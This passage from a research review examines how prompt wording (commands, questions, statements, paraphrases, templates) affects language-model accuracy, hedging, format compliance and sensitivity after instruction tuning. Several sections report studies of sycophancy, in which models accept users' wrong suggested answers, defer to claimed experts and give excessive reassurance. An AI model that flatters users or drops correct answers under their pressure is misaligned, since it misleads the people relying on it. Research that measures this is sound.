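A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely ones. Earlier work, some of it on OPT, had found that prompts with lower perplexity gave higher accuracy. Commands tended to have lower perplexity than statements, so perplexity could have explained part of the difference in accuracy between moods.

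The data do not support the explanation that more predictable prompts produce higher accuracy. Leidinger and colleagues calculated rank correlations between perplexity and accuracy for each model and dataset. Of the 30 correlations, 6 significantly linked lower perplexity to higher accuracy, 9 significantly linked it to lower accuracy, and 15 were not significant. On CB, the correlation was −0.59 for OPT-30B and +0.46 for LLaMA, so more predictable prompts were associated with higher accuracy for OPT-30B and lower accuracy for LLaMA. Prompt length, word frequency and the number of meanings a word has did not consistently explain accuracy either.

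### Replications on newer models

The nearest thing to a replication is *RCScore*, by Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025), which tested ten instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt consisted of a problem, two sentences of instruction and a short outline for the solution and answer. Only the two sentences changed, and the main verbs stayed the same. The table shows the first of the two sentences and the average accuracy of the ten models on two sets of mathematics problems, with each model always choosing its likeliest next token:

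| Mood | First sentence | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | The problem should be solved step by step. | 61.2 | 89.1 |
| Question | Could you solve the problem step by step? | 60.9 | 88.5 |
| Exclamation | How important it is to solve the problem step by step! | 61.2 | 88.4 |
| Command | Solve the problem step by step. | 60.9 | 89.0 |

Grammatical mood made almost no difference to average accuracy across the models. Even exclamations, an unusual way to phrase a request, scored within a point of commands on both sets.

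Jang and colleagues instead emphasise that instruction style can shift accuracy by up to 16.7 points. This figure comes from Qwen2.5-72B on AIME, a set of 30 competition problems, with random sampling switched on. The model solved nine problems with the statement, seven with the command and four with the exclamation. Each model answered each version once, and an unlucky sample could easily change a result by two problems, which is the difference between the statement and the command.

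These statements did not lag behind as many of Leidinger and colleagues' did, probably because they are a different kind of statement. "The problem should be solved step by step" describes what to do and gives no hint about the answer. Newer models may also be better at recognising indirect requests, but the two studies cannot establish this because their wording differs too. Jang and colleagues' prompts have a similar confound, since a mathematics problem followed by "Answer:" makes the task obvious.

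Neither study covers system prompts, the standing instructions an application's developer gives a model. *Imperative Interference* (2026) compares commands with statements in system prompts and recommends statements. It reports that instructions written as commands supported one another in English but competed in Spanish. Much of its evidence comes from one model judging its own output, so the recommendation needs independent testing.

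### Mood and agreement with the user

Recent research on grammatical mood has mostly measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to favour what the user seems to believe or want to hear. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute ran controlled experiments comparing questions with other inputs. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, they found that sycophancy rose from questions to statements to expressions of conviction.

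Changing "Is my plan sound?" to "My plan is sound" changes the grammatical mood but also reveals the user's opinion, which has a different effect from the one in the accuracy studies. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, kept a question in every prompt and varied only the accompanying opinion, as in "I think the answer is X. What do you think the answer is?" They tested 14 instruction-tuned models on about 42,000 factual questions. Every model was most accurate when the user's suggestion was right and least accurate when it was wrong. Ending a prompt with a question therefore does not protect against sycophancy if the user has already suggested an answer.

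The wording of the opinion also mattered, and models followed hesitant suggestions least. The largest effect came from "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?", which lowered average accuracy to 28% when X was wrong, 29 points below the accuracy with no opinion. But this version also changes the question, since someone who says what "we" think and then asks what "we" think could reasonably expect to hear X again. The next strongest version, which attributed the wrong answer to an expert, lowered accuracy by 16 points.

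Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, varied the mood of the opinion itself. They added a nudge towards or away from an answer just before the instruction to answer, and wrote the nudges as statements, questions and commands with different degrees of certainty. Their score, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

S = log₁₀(share choosing the answer when nudged towards it ÷ share choosing it when nudged away)

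If a model picks response A in 80% of cases when nudged towards it and 40% when nudged away, S is log₁₀(2), or about 0.3. A score of 0 means the nudge had no effect.

Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral Large 3, judged moral dilemmas, pairs of written answers and debate questions. Bhalla and Gligorić conclude that commands were the strongest and most consistent trigger. When Llama 4 Scout compared written answers, its score rose from 0.28 with tentative commands to 1.83 with confident ones, while its score with questions stayed near zero. But on moral dilemmas, Mistral scored higher with statements (0.54, 0.68 and 0.70 as confidence increased) than with the corresponding commands (0.27, 0.51 and 0.64).

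The size of these scores can also mislead. Because the constant is one millionth, S can approach 6 if a model never chooses an answer when nudged away from it. Mistral's highest score, 5.97 with confident commands, probably means that it chose response A about 93% of the time with one nudge and never with the other. That is a large effect, but a few such values can dominate an average. Scores for commands are also hard to interpret, because a model that gives the answer it was told to give may be following an instruction rather than flattering anyone.

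In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) found no systematic effect of mood. They wrote 300 descriptions of romantic problems and made eight versions of each, four of which contained the user's doubts in different forms. For a user who felt jealous despite a partner's reassurance, the versions ended like this:

- Statement: "I don't know if I should stop feeling this way."
- Question: "Should I stop feeling this way?"
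- Command: "Tell me if I should stop feeling this way."
- Conditional: the whole description became an "if" clause before the question.

The other four versions defended the user's position. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash answered all of them, and the researchers and automated judges rated the replies. These are the shares of first replies to the doubtful versions that the human raters marked as sycophantic:

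| Model and type of sycophancy | Statement | Conditional | Question | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, excessive reassurance | 64% | 59% | 58% | 46% |
| GPT-5 Mini, vague advice | 79% | 68% | 77% | 59% |
| GPT-5 Mini, accepting the user's premises | 87% | 56% | 51% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, excessive reassurance | 63% | 40% | 59% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, vague advice | 45% | 32% | 25% | 27% |
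| Gemini 3 Flash, accepting the user's premises | 61% | 46% | 40% | 51% |

Statements have the highest figure in every row, which fits Dubois and colleagues' result better than Choi and colleagues' own conclusion. The pattern was less regular in the versions that defended the user's position, and the automated ratings often disagreed with the human ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the human raters found uncritical acceptance of premises least often after questions, at 40%, while the automated judge chosen for that measure found it most often after questions, at 56%. The statements also make no request, and reassurance is a natural reply to someone who only describes a feeling, so this could explain the higher figures without any tendency to flatter.

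Both models gave less reassurance in response to commands than to questions, although both wordings make the same request. This contrasts with Bhalla and Gligorić's result for commands, but their commands, unlike "Tell me if I should stop feeling this way", included an opinion.

### Demanding a straight answer

Forceful wording can change how confident an answer sounds. *Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a high-school student's first paper, tested this with 50 factual questions and 50 matters of opinion. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered three versions of every question, giving 900 replies. The first version was the plain question, the second invited the model to share caveats, and the third added "I need a straight answer. No maybes, no qualifiers, just tell me."

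GPT-4o-mini then rated the hedging in each reply, from 0 for none to 4 for a reply that avoids commitment:

| Version | Factual questions | Matters of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Invitation to share caveats | 0.81 | 2.38 |
| Plain question | 0.07 | 1.59 |
| Demand for a straight answer | 0.00 | 0.43 |

The effect on matters of opinion is large enough to be convincing even though the scoring is rough. A human rater gave the same score as GPT-4o-mini to 67 of 100 sampled replies and came within one point on 92.

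The experiment does not show that the command form caused the change. "No maybes, no qualifiers" is an instruction to leave out hedges, and the opposite version includes a request for caveats, so the models may have just followed those instructions. The demand also adds urgency, and its first sentence is a statement, not a command. A better test of grammatical mood would compare "Is remote work better than office work?" with "Tell me whether remote work is better than office work", with nothing else added.

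The study did not measure accuracy, so less hedging does not mean the answers were more accurate. In response to one demand, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that eating meat is unethical, then wrote that this reply was misleading because the question has no simple answer.

### Evidence on infinitival directives

None of these studies isolates directives such as "Your task is to classify this review". Leidinger and colleagues' mood prompts do not include this form. Jang and colleagues unintentionally come closest. The second sentence of their statement version is "The answer is to be suggested in the following format", and their exclamation contains "to solve". Both versions name the action with an infinitive and did about as well as the command. But the statement's infinitive is passive, the other prompt is an exclamation, and neither presents the task as the model's own.

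Šekrst and Karlić give a theoretical reason to expect little difference, arguing that "I ask you to translate" conveys nothing more than the plain command. The same seems true of "Your task is to translate" when it stands alone. In a long prompt, the phrase might help a model find the request among background information, but that effect would come from the words "your task", not from the infinitive.

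An experiment could separate these possibilities with five versions of each request:

| Version | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Classify this review as positive or negative. | Plain command |
| Your task is to classify this review as positive or negative. | Infinitival directive |
| Your task: classify this review as positive or negative. | The words "your task" with a command |
| You will classify this review as positive or negative. | Statement without an infinitive marked by "to" |
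| Can you classify this review as positive or negative? | Question |

If the second and third versions did equally well and both beat the first, the words "your task" would be responsible. If the second did better or worse than the third, the infinitive would be a more likely cause, though the small differences in length and punctuation could also contribute. The researchers would need many tasks and verbs, because a result for "classify" might not hold for "summarize". They should run the same prompts on a base model and its tuned version, place the request in both short and long prompts, and leave out cues such as "Answer:" in half the trials. They should also let the models write freely instead of comparing only the probabilities of the two labels.

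The test would have to be large. When two phrasings are about equally accurate, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(q ÷ n)

where n is the number of examples and q is the share of examples that the model gets right with exactly one of the two phrasings. If q is 6%, then 500 examples give a margin of about 2 percentage points, which is as large as most of the differences between commands and questions reported so far. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 2,300 examples for each model.

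## Whether instruction tuning makes models more sensitive to wording

The claim that instruction tuning makes models more sensitive to wording covers any change that leaves the task the same, such as turning a command into a question, substituting a synonym, or relabeling the answer line. The most direct test compares a base model with its tuned version on the same reworded requests. Researchers have done this several times with conflicting results, partly because they measure sensitivity in different ways.

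### Three measures of sensitivity

The simplest measure of sensitivity to wording is the spread, which is the accuracy with the best phrasing minus the accuracy with the worst. If three phrasings of a request give accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90%, the spread is 20 points. The spread shows how much an unlucky choice of phrasing could lower accuracy. But it depends on only two phrasings, and testing more can widen the spread but never narrow it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites a well-known result by Sclar and colleagues, who found spreads of up to 76 points between prompts that differed only in formatting, such as separators, capitals and spacing. That figure is their most extreme case, so it is little evidence of the typical spread.

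The standard deviation takes every phrasing into account. For K phrasings with accuracies a₁ to a_K and an average of ā,

standard deviation = √([(a₁ − ā)² + … + (a_K − ā)²] ÷ (K − 1))

For 70%, 80% and 90%, this is 10 points.

Both measures use average accuracy, so they can miss changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 80 of a 100-question test correctly with one phrasing and questions 21 to 100 with another. Its accuracy is 80% both times, so the spread and the standard deviation are zero, even though 20 answers changed from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right.

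Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, proposed an index that does not use correct answers at all. If a model is insensitive to wording, a given response should be about equally probable after any phrasing of the request. Let x₁ to x_N be N phrasings of one request, let yⱼ be the response that the model writes to xⱼ, and let Lⱼ be the number of tokens in yⱼ. The model's sensitivity on this request is

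ψ = [1 ÷ (N(N − 1))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ |log p(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log p(yⱼ | xⱼ)| ÷ Lⱼ

The sums cover every pair of phrasings, including each phrasing paired with itself, which adds zero. Dividing by Lⱼ stops long responses from dominating. POSIX, short for "prompt sensitivity index", is the average of ψ over all requests in a dataset.

Suppose a prompt has two phrasings, the command "Classify this review" and the question "Can you classify this review?" The model's 4-token response to the command has a log-probability of −2 after the command and −6 after the question, a change of 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0 per token. Its 5-token response to the question has a log-probability of −3 after the question and −5 after the command, a change of 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4 per token. Dividing the total of 1.4 by N(N − 1) = 2 gives an index of 0.7, which means that switching the phrasing typically changes the probability of each token by a factor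 of about two.

### Base models against their tuned versions

Chatterjee and colleagues calculated POSIX for five base models and their tuned versions. For each request they made 20 versions with spelling errors, 20 with different templates and 20 paraphrases, which GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote. The templates kept the wording of the request and changed only the labels and punctuation around it, for example from "Q:" to "QUESTION:". The requests came from Alpaca, which is mostly open-ended, and from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects. Each cell gives the base model's score, then the tuned version's:

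| Models | Alpaca, paraphrases | Alpaca, templates | MMLU, paraphrases | MMLU, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.252 → 0.660 | 0.202 → 0.164 | 0.160 → 0.135 | 1.120 → 0.809 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.225 → 0.592 | 0.177 → 0.134 | 0.093 → 0.095 | 1.160 → 0.858 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.249 → 0.413 | 0.150 → 0.150 | 0.110 → 0.134 | 1.106 → 1.048 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.242 → 0.296 | 0.217 → 0.124 | 0.108 → 0.126 | 1.222 → 1.464 |
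| OLMo-7B | 0.281 → 0.633 | 0.369 → 0.192 | 0.189 → 0.831 | 1.672 → 1.499 |

On open-ended requests, every tuned model was more sensitive to paraphrases than its base version, and the score more than doubled in three of the five pairs. Template sensitivity fell in four pairs and stayed the same in the other. On multiple-choice questions, paraphrase sensitivity rose sharply for OLMo, changed little for most of the others and fell slightly for Llama-2-7B. Template sensitivity fell for every model except Mistral.

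The rise on open-ended paraphrases is the best evidence that tuning makes models more sensitive to wording. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, the study of training losses discussed earlier, also found that conventionally tuned models are often more sensitive than their base versions. But a higher POSIX score is not necessarily a fault.

### What a higher POSIX score can mean

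POSIX does not measure whether a response does the task, so a base model whose responses depend little on the request can look more stable than a tuned model whose responses address it. This may explain some of the base models' low sensitivity scores on Alpaca.

Some of the paraphrases also change what the user is asking for. For example, the paraphrases of "How much do you know about Buddhism?" included "Are you familiar with the principles of Buddhism?" and "Can you share your knowledge of Buddhism with me?" A good assistant might answer the first paraphrase with a short "yes" and the second with several paragraphs. POSIX counts that difference as sensitivity to wording, though it is closer to responsiveness to what the user asked.

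A model might give the same advice in different words, beginning "Store fresh berries in the fridge" after one phrasing and "To keep berries fresh, refrigerate them" after another. If each opening is much more probable after its own phrasing than after the other, the score will be high even though the meaning hasn't changed. Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge that responses with the same meaning can have very different probabilities. Tuning may make this more common by teaching a model to concentrate its probability on one way of answering, while a base model spreads its probability over many possible continuations.

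All five tuned models were also more sensitive than their base models to typos in open-ended requests, with scores rising from 0.146 to 0.246 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.355 to 0.646 for OLMo. Paraphrases that change the meaning of a request cannot explain this increase, because a typo rarely changes what someone wants. Differences in word choice could still explain it, as could base models ignoring the request.

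The tuned models had also been through preference training. To isolate instruction tuning, Chatterjee and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on the FLAN dataset alone:

| Change to the prompt | Llama-2 base | Llama-2 FLAN only | Llama-2 chat | Mistral base | Mistral FLAN only | Mistral instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, paraphrases | 0.252 | 0.267 | 0.660 | 0.242 | 0.278 | 0.296 |
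| Alpaca, spelling errors | 0.146 | 0.317 | 0.246 | 0.180 | 0.284 | 0.195 |
| MMLU, templates | 1.120 | 0.229 | 0.809 | 1.222 | 0.668 | 1.464 |

Tuning on FLAN barely raised sensitivity to paraphrasing, so almost all of the large rise in Llama-2's chat version must come from something else in its training. The cause could be preference training or a different kind of instruction data, since FLAN's answers are mostly short and a chat model learns to write long ones. FLAN did make both models more sensitive to typos, but it made them much less sensitive to the template of a multiple-choice question, probably because it contains many such questions in many templates. The effect of instruction tuning therefore depends heavily on the data.

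Adding a worked example to the prompt changed the comparison again. On MMLU paraphrases, one example lowered the sensitivity score of base Llama-2-7B from 0.160 to 0.035 and that of its chat version from 0.135 to 0.064, so the chat model went from being the more stable of the two to the less stable. An example shows the model what kind of answer should follow, which a base model otherwise has to infer from the wording.

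### A larger comparison with the opposite result

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models and found that nearly all the tuned ones were less sensitive than their base versions. Their measure is based on how groups of words in a question jointly affect the probability of the correct answer.

In "Which one of these animals does NOT lay eggs?", the words "lay" and "eggs" together have an effect that neither has alone. Qin and colleagues call this an interaction. They estimate interactions by masking different combinations of words and recording how the model's output changes. Then they alter the template and check whether the interactions stay the same. If an interaction has strength a with one template and b with the other, its instability is

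instability = |a − b| ÷ [(|a| + |b|) ÷ 2]

Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in one prompt moved the interaction between "lay" and "eggs" from 0.6242 to 0.6076, an instability of about 0.03. The same change moved the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" from 0.5175 to −0.0594. Whenever the sign flips, the instability is 2, the highest possible value. A model's score is the average instability of its stronger interactions. Scores ranged from 1.268 for the tuned Qwen2.5-72B to 1.752 for base Mistral-7B, so even the most stable model had many interactions that changed substantially.

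Most of this evidence concerns formatting. The five templates in the main test differed only in details such as capitals and separators, and Chatterjee and colleagues also found most tuned models less sensitive to such changes. But Qin and colleagues then repeated the comparison with paraphrases and reordered instructions on Dolly-15k, a dataset that includes open-ended questions. Tuned models were again less sensitive, which conflicts with the POSIX result for Alpaca.

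The difference in metric may explain the conflict. Qin and colleagues measure the probability of a token from the correct answer, whereas POSIX uses the probability of the model's entire response. A tuned model could become more consistent in the content of its answers while varying their phrasing more, which would move the two metrics in opposite directions. Neither metric directly counts how often an answer changes from right to wrong. Qin and colleagues' scores tend to be lower for models that answer more consistently, but most interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same.

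### Phrasings that were missing from the training data

A tuned model may handle the phrasings it saw in training well and others less well. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, compared instructions from the models' own training data with new ones by 36 graduate students in language processing. The students wrote 319 instructions for MMLU and for a selection of tasks from BIG-bench, a large and varied benchmark. These are the average accuracies:

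| Model | Familiar instructions | New instructions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 3 billion parameters | 57.3 | 54.2 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5, 11 billion | 61.4 | 59.2 | −2.2 |
| T0++, 11 billion | 52.6 | 49.8 | −2.8 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 44.1 | 38.5 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca, 13 billion | 49.1 | 43.9 | −5.2 |

The average loss was 3.8 points, although the paper's text gives it as more than five. Accuracy also varied more across the new instructions. For the larger Flan-T5, the standard deviation was 5.2 points with new instructions and 2.1 with familiar ones.

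Much of the loss in accuracy comes from a few kinds of task. The Alpaca models lost about 15 points on classification tasks with several categories, while four of the five models changed by less than a point on MMLU. Sun and colleagues suggest that new instructions for multiple-choice questions tend to resemble familiar ones because there are a limited number of ways to ask for A, B, C or D. The model's hidden states for new and familiar instructions were closer together on MMLU than on the other tasks. Across individual instructions, though, the distance between hidden states was only weakly related to the loss of accuracy.

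In another test, the larger Flan-T5 did better on average with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right task. The wrong instruction asked for the same type of answer, and the researchers counted the most likely of the allowed answers as the model's choice. With the answer format fixed, the model could often work out the task from the input, much as T0++ did when Webson and Pavlick asked it about grammar.

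These experiments show that tuned models depended somewhat on familiar wording, but they don't show that tuning increased overall sensitivity, because Sun and colleagues did not test the base models. The published instructions may also be better written than the students'. If a base model also did worse with the students' instructions, their quality would be the likelier explanation, whereas familiarity would be likelier if it did equally well with both.

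Familiarity might also come from pretraining. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) tested whether the paraphrases that improved a model's performance were closer to passages in FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and found no evidence that they were. This does not contradict Sun and colleagues' result, because similarity to web text is different from similarity to instructions the model was trained on.

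### Further tuning on a single task

Companies often tune a released model further for one job. Choi (2026), in *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?*, measured how this affects sensitivity to wording. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the results cover the effect of further training, not the initial tuning that turns a base model into an assistant.

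The task was to label a passage "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" according to whether it answers a search query. Choi trained each model on 10,000 query-passage pairs from the MS MARCO dataset, with the same instruction before every pair. The model then ranked 100 candidate passages for each test query by how much more probable it made "Relevant" than "Irrelevant". The ranking score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages are near the top of the first ten results.

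For the test, Choi used ten instructions that did not appear in training and calculated the standard deviation of the ten ranking scores. One set of training runs used a short instruction, and another used a long one that defined "relevant" and ruled out passages that merely touch on the topic. The table shows the standard deviation before and after training, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Before | After, short instruction | After, long instruction |
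|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

Training cut sensitivity by 67% to 71% in the smallest Qwen model and by 54% to 57% in the 4-billion-parameter one. Average performance also rose. With the short training instruction, the smallest model's worst score after training (0.480) was slightly above its best score before (0.475), so training mattered more than the choice of phrasing.

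The 8-billion-parameter model shows no clear change in sensitivity. Its sensitivity fell after training with the short instruction and rose after training with the long one, but the interval for each change includes zero. The difference between the two is more reliable, with sensitivity 0.0103 higher after training with the long instruction (95% interval 0.0021 to 0.0173). Training with a third instruction, which also ruled out passages that were merely on the topic, gave almost the same difference from the short one. Gemma's difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant, and Mistral's was not in that direction.

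The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the long instruction scored lowest, at 0.690, with the shortest test instruction, "Does the passage answer the query?" followed by the two labels. That is slightly below its score of 0.702 before training, although its average over all ten instructions rose. Perhaps the model had learned to rely on a definition that the short question does not contain.

One of the other test instructions contains the infinitival directive "Your task is to decide whether the passage answers the query", which allows a rough comparison with that question. Before training, the smallest model scored 0.200 with the question and 0.415 with the directive, while the gap was only 0.017 in the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. The directive is part of a much longer prompt that also explains when to use each label, so its advantage in the small model probably comes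 more from the explanation than from the infinitive.

### How the scoring method changes the result

Choi repeated the experiment with Qwen3-8B on ESCI, a dataset of product searches, and obtained the answers in two ways. In free generation, the model wrote a label. In forced choice, Choi compared the probabilities of the two labels and took the higher. These are the standard deviations of accuracy across ten instructions:

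| Method | Before training | After, first ESCI instruction | After, last ESCI instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free generation | 0.0121 | 0.0141 | 0.0171 |
| Forced choice | 0.0136 | 0.0119 | 0.0138 |

Training seems to have made the model more sensitive to wording with free generation, but seems to have made little difference with forced choice. The model wrote a valid label more than 99.8% of the time, so badly formatted answers cannot explain the disagreement. Average accuracy was also almost the same under both methods.

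However, the changes are small, and Choi gives no margins of error for them. The published accuracies look like multiples of 1/600, which suggests a test set of about 600 products, so a few borderline products could shift each figure.

The ten test instructions included the two that Choi had used for training. Without those two, the standard deviation for free generation, recalculated from the average accuracies, is about 0.013 before training, 0.007 after training on the first instruction and 0.014 after training on the last. Part of the apparent rise therefore reflects unusually good performance on the training instructions, which would benefit a user who keeps to their wording.

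Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier research comes from how researchers scored the answers. They tested seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which varied the instruction, the answer labels and the way of asking for a response. They scored the answers both with standard automatic methods and with another language model. They gave this second model the question, the correct answer and the reply, and used it to check whether the two answers meant the same.

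The difference was largest for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. When the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answer and the judge assessed it, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. A template that labels the options "(1)" instead of "A" can make the expected label improbable without affecting the model's ability to answer the question.

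Model rankings also became steadier with the judge. Hua and colleagues ranked four open models separately under each template, then calculated how well the rankings agreed, where 1 means the same order every time. On ARC-Challenge, agreement rose from 0.30 with the automatic method to 0.92 with the judge. On a mathematics benchmark, agreement was already 0.96 with an automatic method that recognises equivalent formulas, so the problem is crude scoring rather than automatic scoring in general.

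This criticism applies to several of the studies above. Sun and colleagues also took the most likely listed option as the answer, so part of the Alpaca models' 15-point loss could come from the scoring. But sensitivity does not disappear in Hua and colleagues' own data. They had people check one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, this happened for 48%. Average accuracy can still stay nearly constant, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

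Hua and colleagues did not test base models either. Using a judge would not be enough to compare base models with instruction-tuned ones, because the judge would still need a rule for scoring a base model that answers the question and then writes three more questions.

### People given reworded instructions

Survey researchers have long known that people also react to wording, so perfect stability may be the wrong standard for models. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) gave paid annotators and five instruction-tuned models (7 to 70 billion parameters) the same reworded instructions for subjective tasks, such as rating how offensive a comment is.

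For each text and each version of the instruction, the researchers collected 100 answers from every model and compared their distribution with the answers to a standard instruction. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. One version turned the standard question, "How do you rate", into a command. Averaged over the five models, the results for three of the tasks were:

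| Change to the instruction | Offensiveness | Politeness | Irony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question to command | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Question to command with "please" | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Labels in reverse order | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.26 |

Changing a question to a command had a small effect, and "please" added almost nothing. Two samples of answers to the same prompt would also differ a little by chance, so the true effect may be even smaller. Reversing the order of the labels mattered two to five times as much. Replacing the labels generally had the largest effect, which is partly reasonable because a different scale can call for a different answer.

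The human study covered two tasks and ten versions of the instruction for each, with ten annotators per text and version. It did not include the command, so it cannot show whether people react to that change. The average divergence was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but most of the human figure probably reflects disagreement between individuals, because ten people give a much noisier distribution than 100 samples from a model. The human figures hardly varied between instructions (a standard deviation of 0.03), while the models reacted much more strongly to some changes than to others (0.14).

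In statistical tests that allow for this noise, 8 of the 18 reworded instructions changed people's answers. New labels did so in both tasks. Li, Papay and Klinger conclude that typos and reversed labels affect people less than models. Their tests support this only in part, because reversed labels significantly changed people's ratings of offensiveness, and misspelt labels changed how people classified emotions. "Be careful with your answer" significantly affected people in the emotion task but had very little effect on the models.

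Reacting to new labels is therefore not unique to models. The study included no base models, so it cannot show whether instruction tuning makes models more like people in this respect.

### Why the results point in different directions

The type of task explains much of the disagreement. A multiple-choice question has only a few acceptable outputs, and tuning can teach a model to produce one of them regardless of the template. An open-ended request has many good answers, so the prompt's wording can influence the reply's wording far more. The clearest increases in sensitivity appear on open-ended requests, while most of the decreases appear with formatting changes or on tasks with fixed labels. Leidinger and colleagues also used tasks with fixed labels, and the gaps they measured between commands, questions and statements shrank after tuning more often than they grew.

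Model size affects sensitivity less consistently. Before Choi's training, the smallest Qwen3 model was seven times as sensitive as the largest, and Qin and colleagues also found that larger models were less sensitive within several model families. But Chatterjee and colleagues measured lower sensitivity on MMLU in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion-parameter version. Sadrieh also cites a study by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation across prompts rose slightly, from 0.133 to 0.156, between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat. A very weak model can be stable because it fails with every phrasing. Further tuning can make little difference to a strong model that is already stable, such as Qwen3-8B.

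"Instruction tuning" also refers to different kinds of training in these studies. Choi's models were trained on the same task they were tested on, and the smaller ones became much more stable. FLAN contains many multiple-choice templates, and models tuned on it became more stable when such templates changed. Sun and colleagues' models lost accuracy when the instructions differed from those in their training data. In each case, tuning seems to have helped most with prompts close to the training data, which would explain why it does not make models resistant to rewording in general.

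The evidence does not support the claim that instruction tuning generally makes models more sensitive to wording, or that it reliably makes them less sensitive. Tuning more often reduces sensitivity on tasks with fixed answers. For open-ended requests, a tuned model's reply may depend more on the phrasing than a base model's, but nobody has shown that the replies differ in quality as well as expression.

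The choice of metric matters even when studies use the same models. Sadrieh split the variation in four models' results on individual examples into parts and found that particular combinations of phrasing and example accounted for 54% of it on average, and for over 70% on two of the tasks. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. The phrasing with the highest average accuracy may therefore be the wrong choice for someone classifying one review, and a benchmark standard deviation near zero would not reveal this.

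## How wording affects compliance with format, length and label rules

A model can know an answer and still break the rule about how to give it. If a prompt asks for a one-word label for "I walked out after an hour", the reply "This review is negative" has the right label in the wrong format, while "Positive" has the wrong label in the right format. Leidinger and colleagues' scoring method, which compares only the allowed answers, cannot detect the first mistake. Tests that require the exact label count both replies as wrong, and their scores combine two abilities:

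exact-match accuracy = share of replies in the required format × accuracy among those replies

Wording can have a large effect on measured accuracy solely by changing how often the model follows the required format. Suppose a model labels 100 reviews, writes a bare label for 60 of them and gets 54 of those right. Its exact-match accuracy is 54%, because answers with extra text count as wrong. If a new phrasing raises the share of bare labels to 95% and the model still gets 90% of those right, its accuracy rises to about 86%, even though it judges the reviews no better than before.

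### How IFEval checks rules by program

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which tests compliance separately from knowledge. Each of its 541 prompts has one or more rules that a short program can check. There are 25 types of rule, such as a minimum word count, a forbidden keyword or a ban on commas.

One rule, for example, requires the model to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake". The program compares that sentence with the end of the reply. If the model has put the sentence in bold, the extra asterisks make the strict check fail. Zhou and colleagues therefore also report a loose score, for which the program checks eight versions of the reply: the original, and every combination of removing the asterisks, the first line and the last line. The reply passes if any version satisfies the rule. This allows a reply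 to pass despite an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but it can also pass a reply that is over the word limit, if removing a line brings it under.

The program does not check whether the reply is true. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. A short reply that names the wrong person still satisfies the limit.

Zhou and colleagues had a model rephrase IFEval's prompts and then edited them by hand, because otherwise a high score might only show that a model can follow one particular phrasing. But IFEval does not systematically pair two phrasings of the same task and rule, so its scores cannot show how much the phrasing matters. The rule against certain keywords is a command ("Do not include keywords"), while the rule requiring a minimum number of placeholders is a statement ("The response must contain at least"). Because these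 rules also differ in what they require, comparing their scores would not show whether commands or statements work better.

### Where the scores stand

In November 2023, GPT-4 followed every rule in 76.9% of IFEval's prompts under the strict check. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, measured GPT-5 at 95.9%, so close to the maximum that IFEval can show little difference between leading models.

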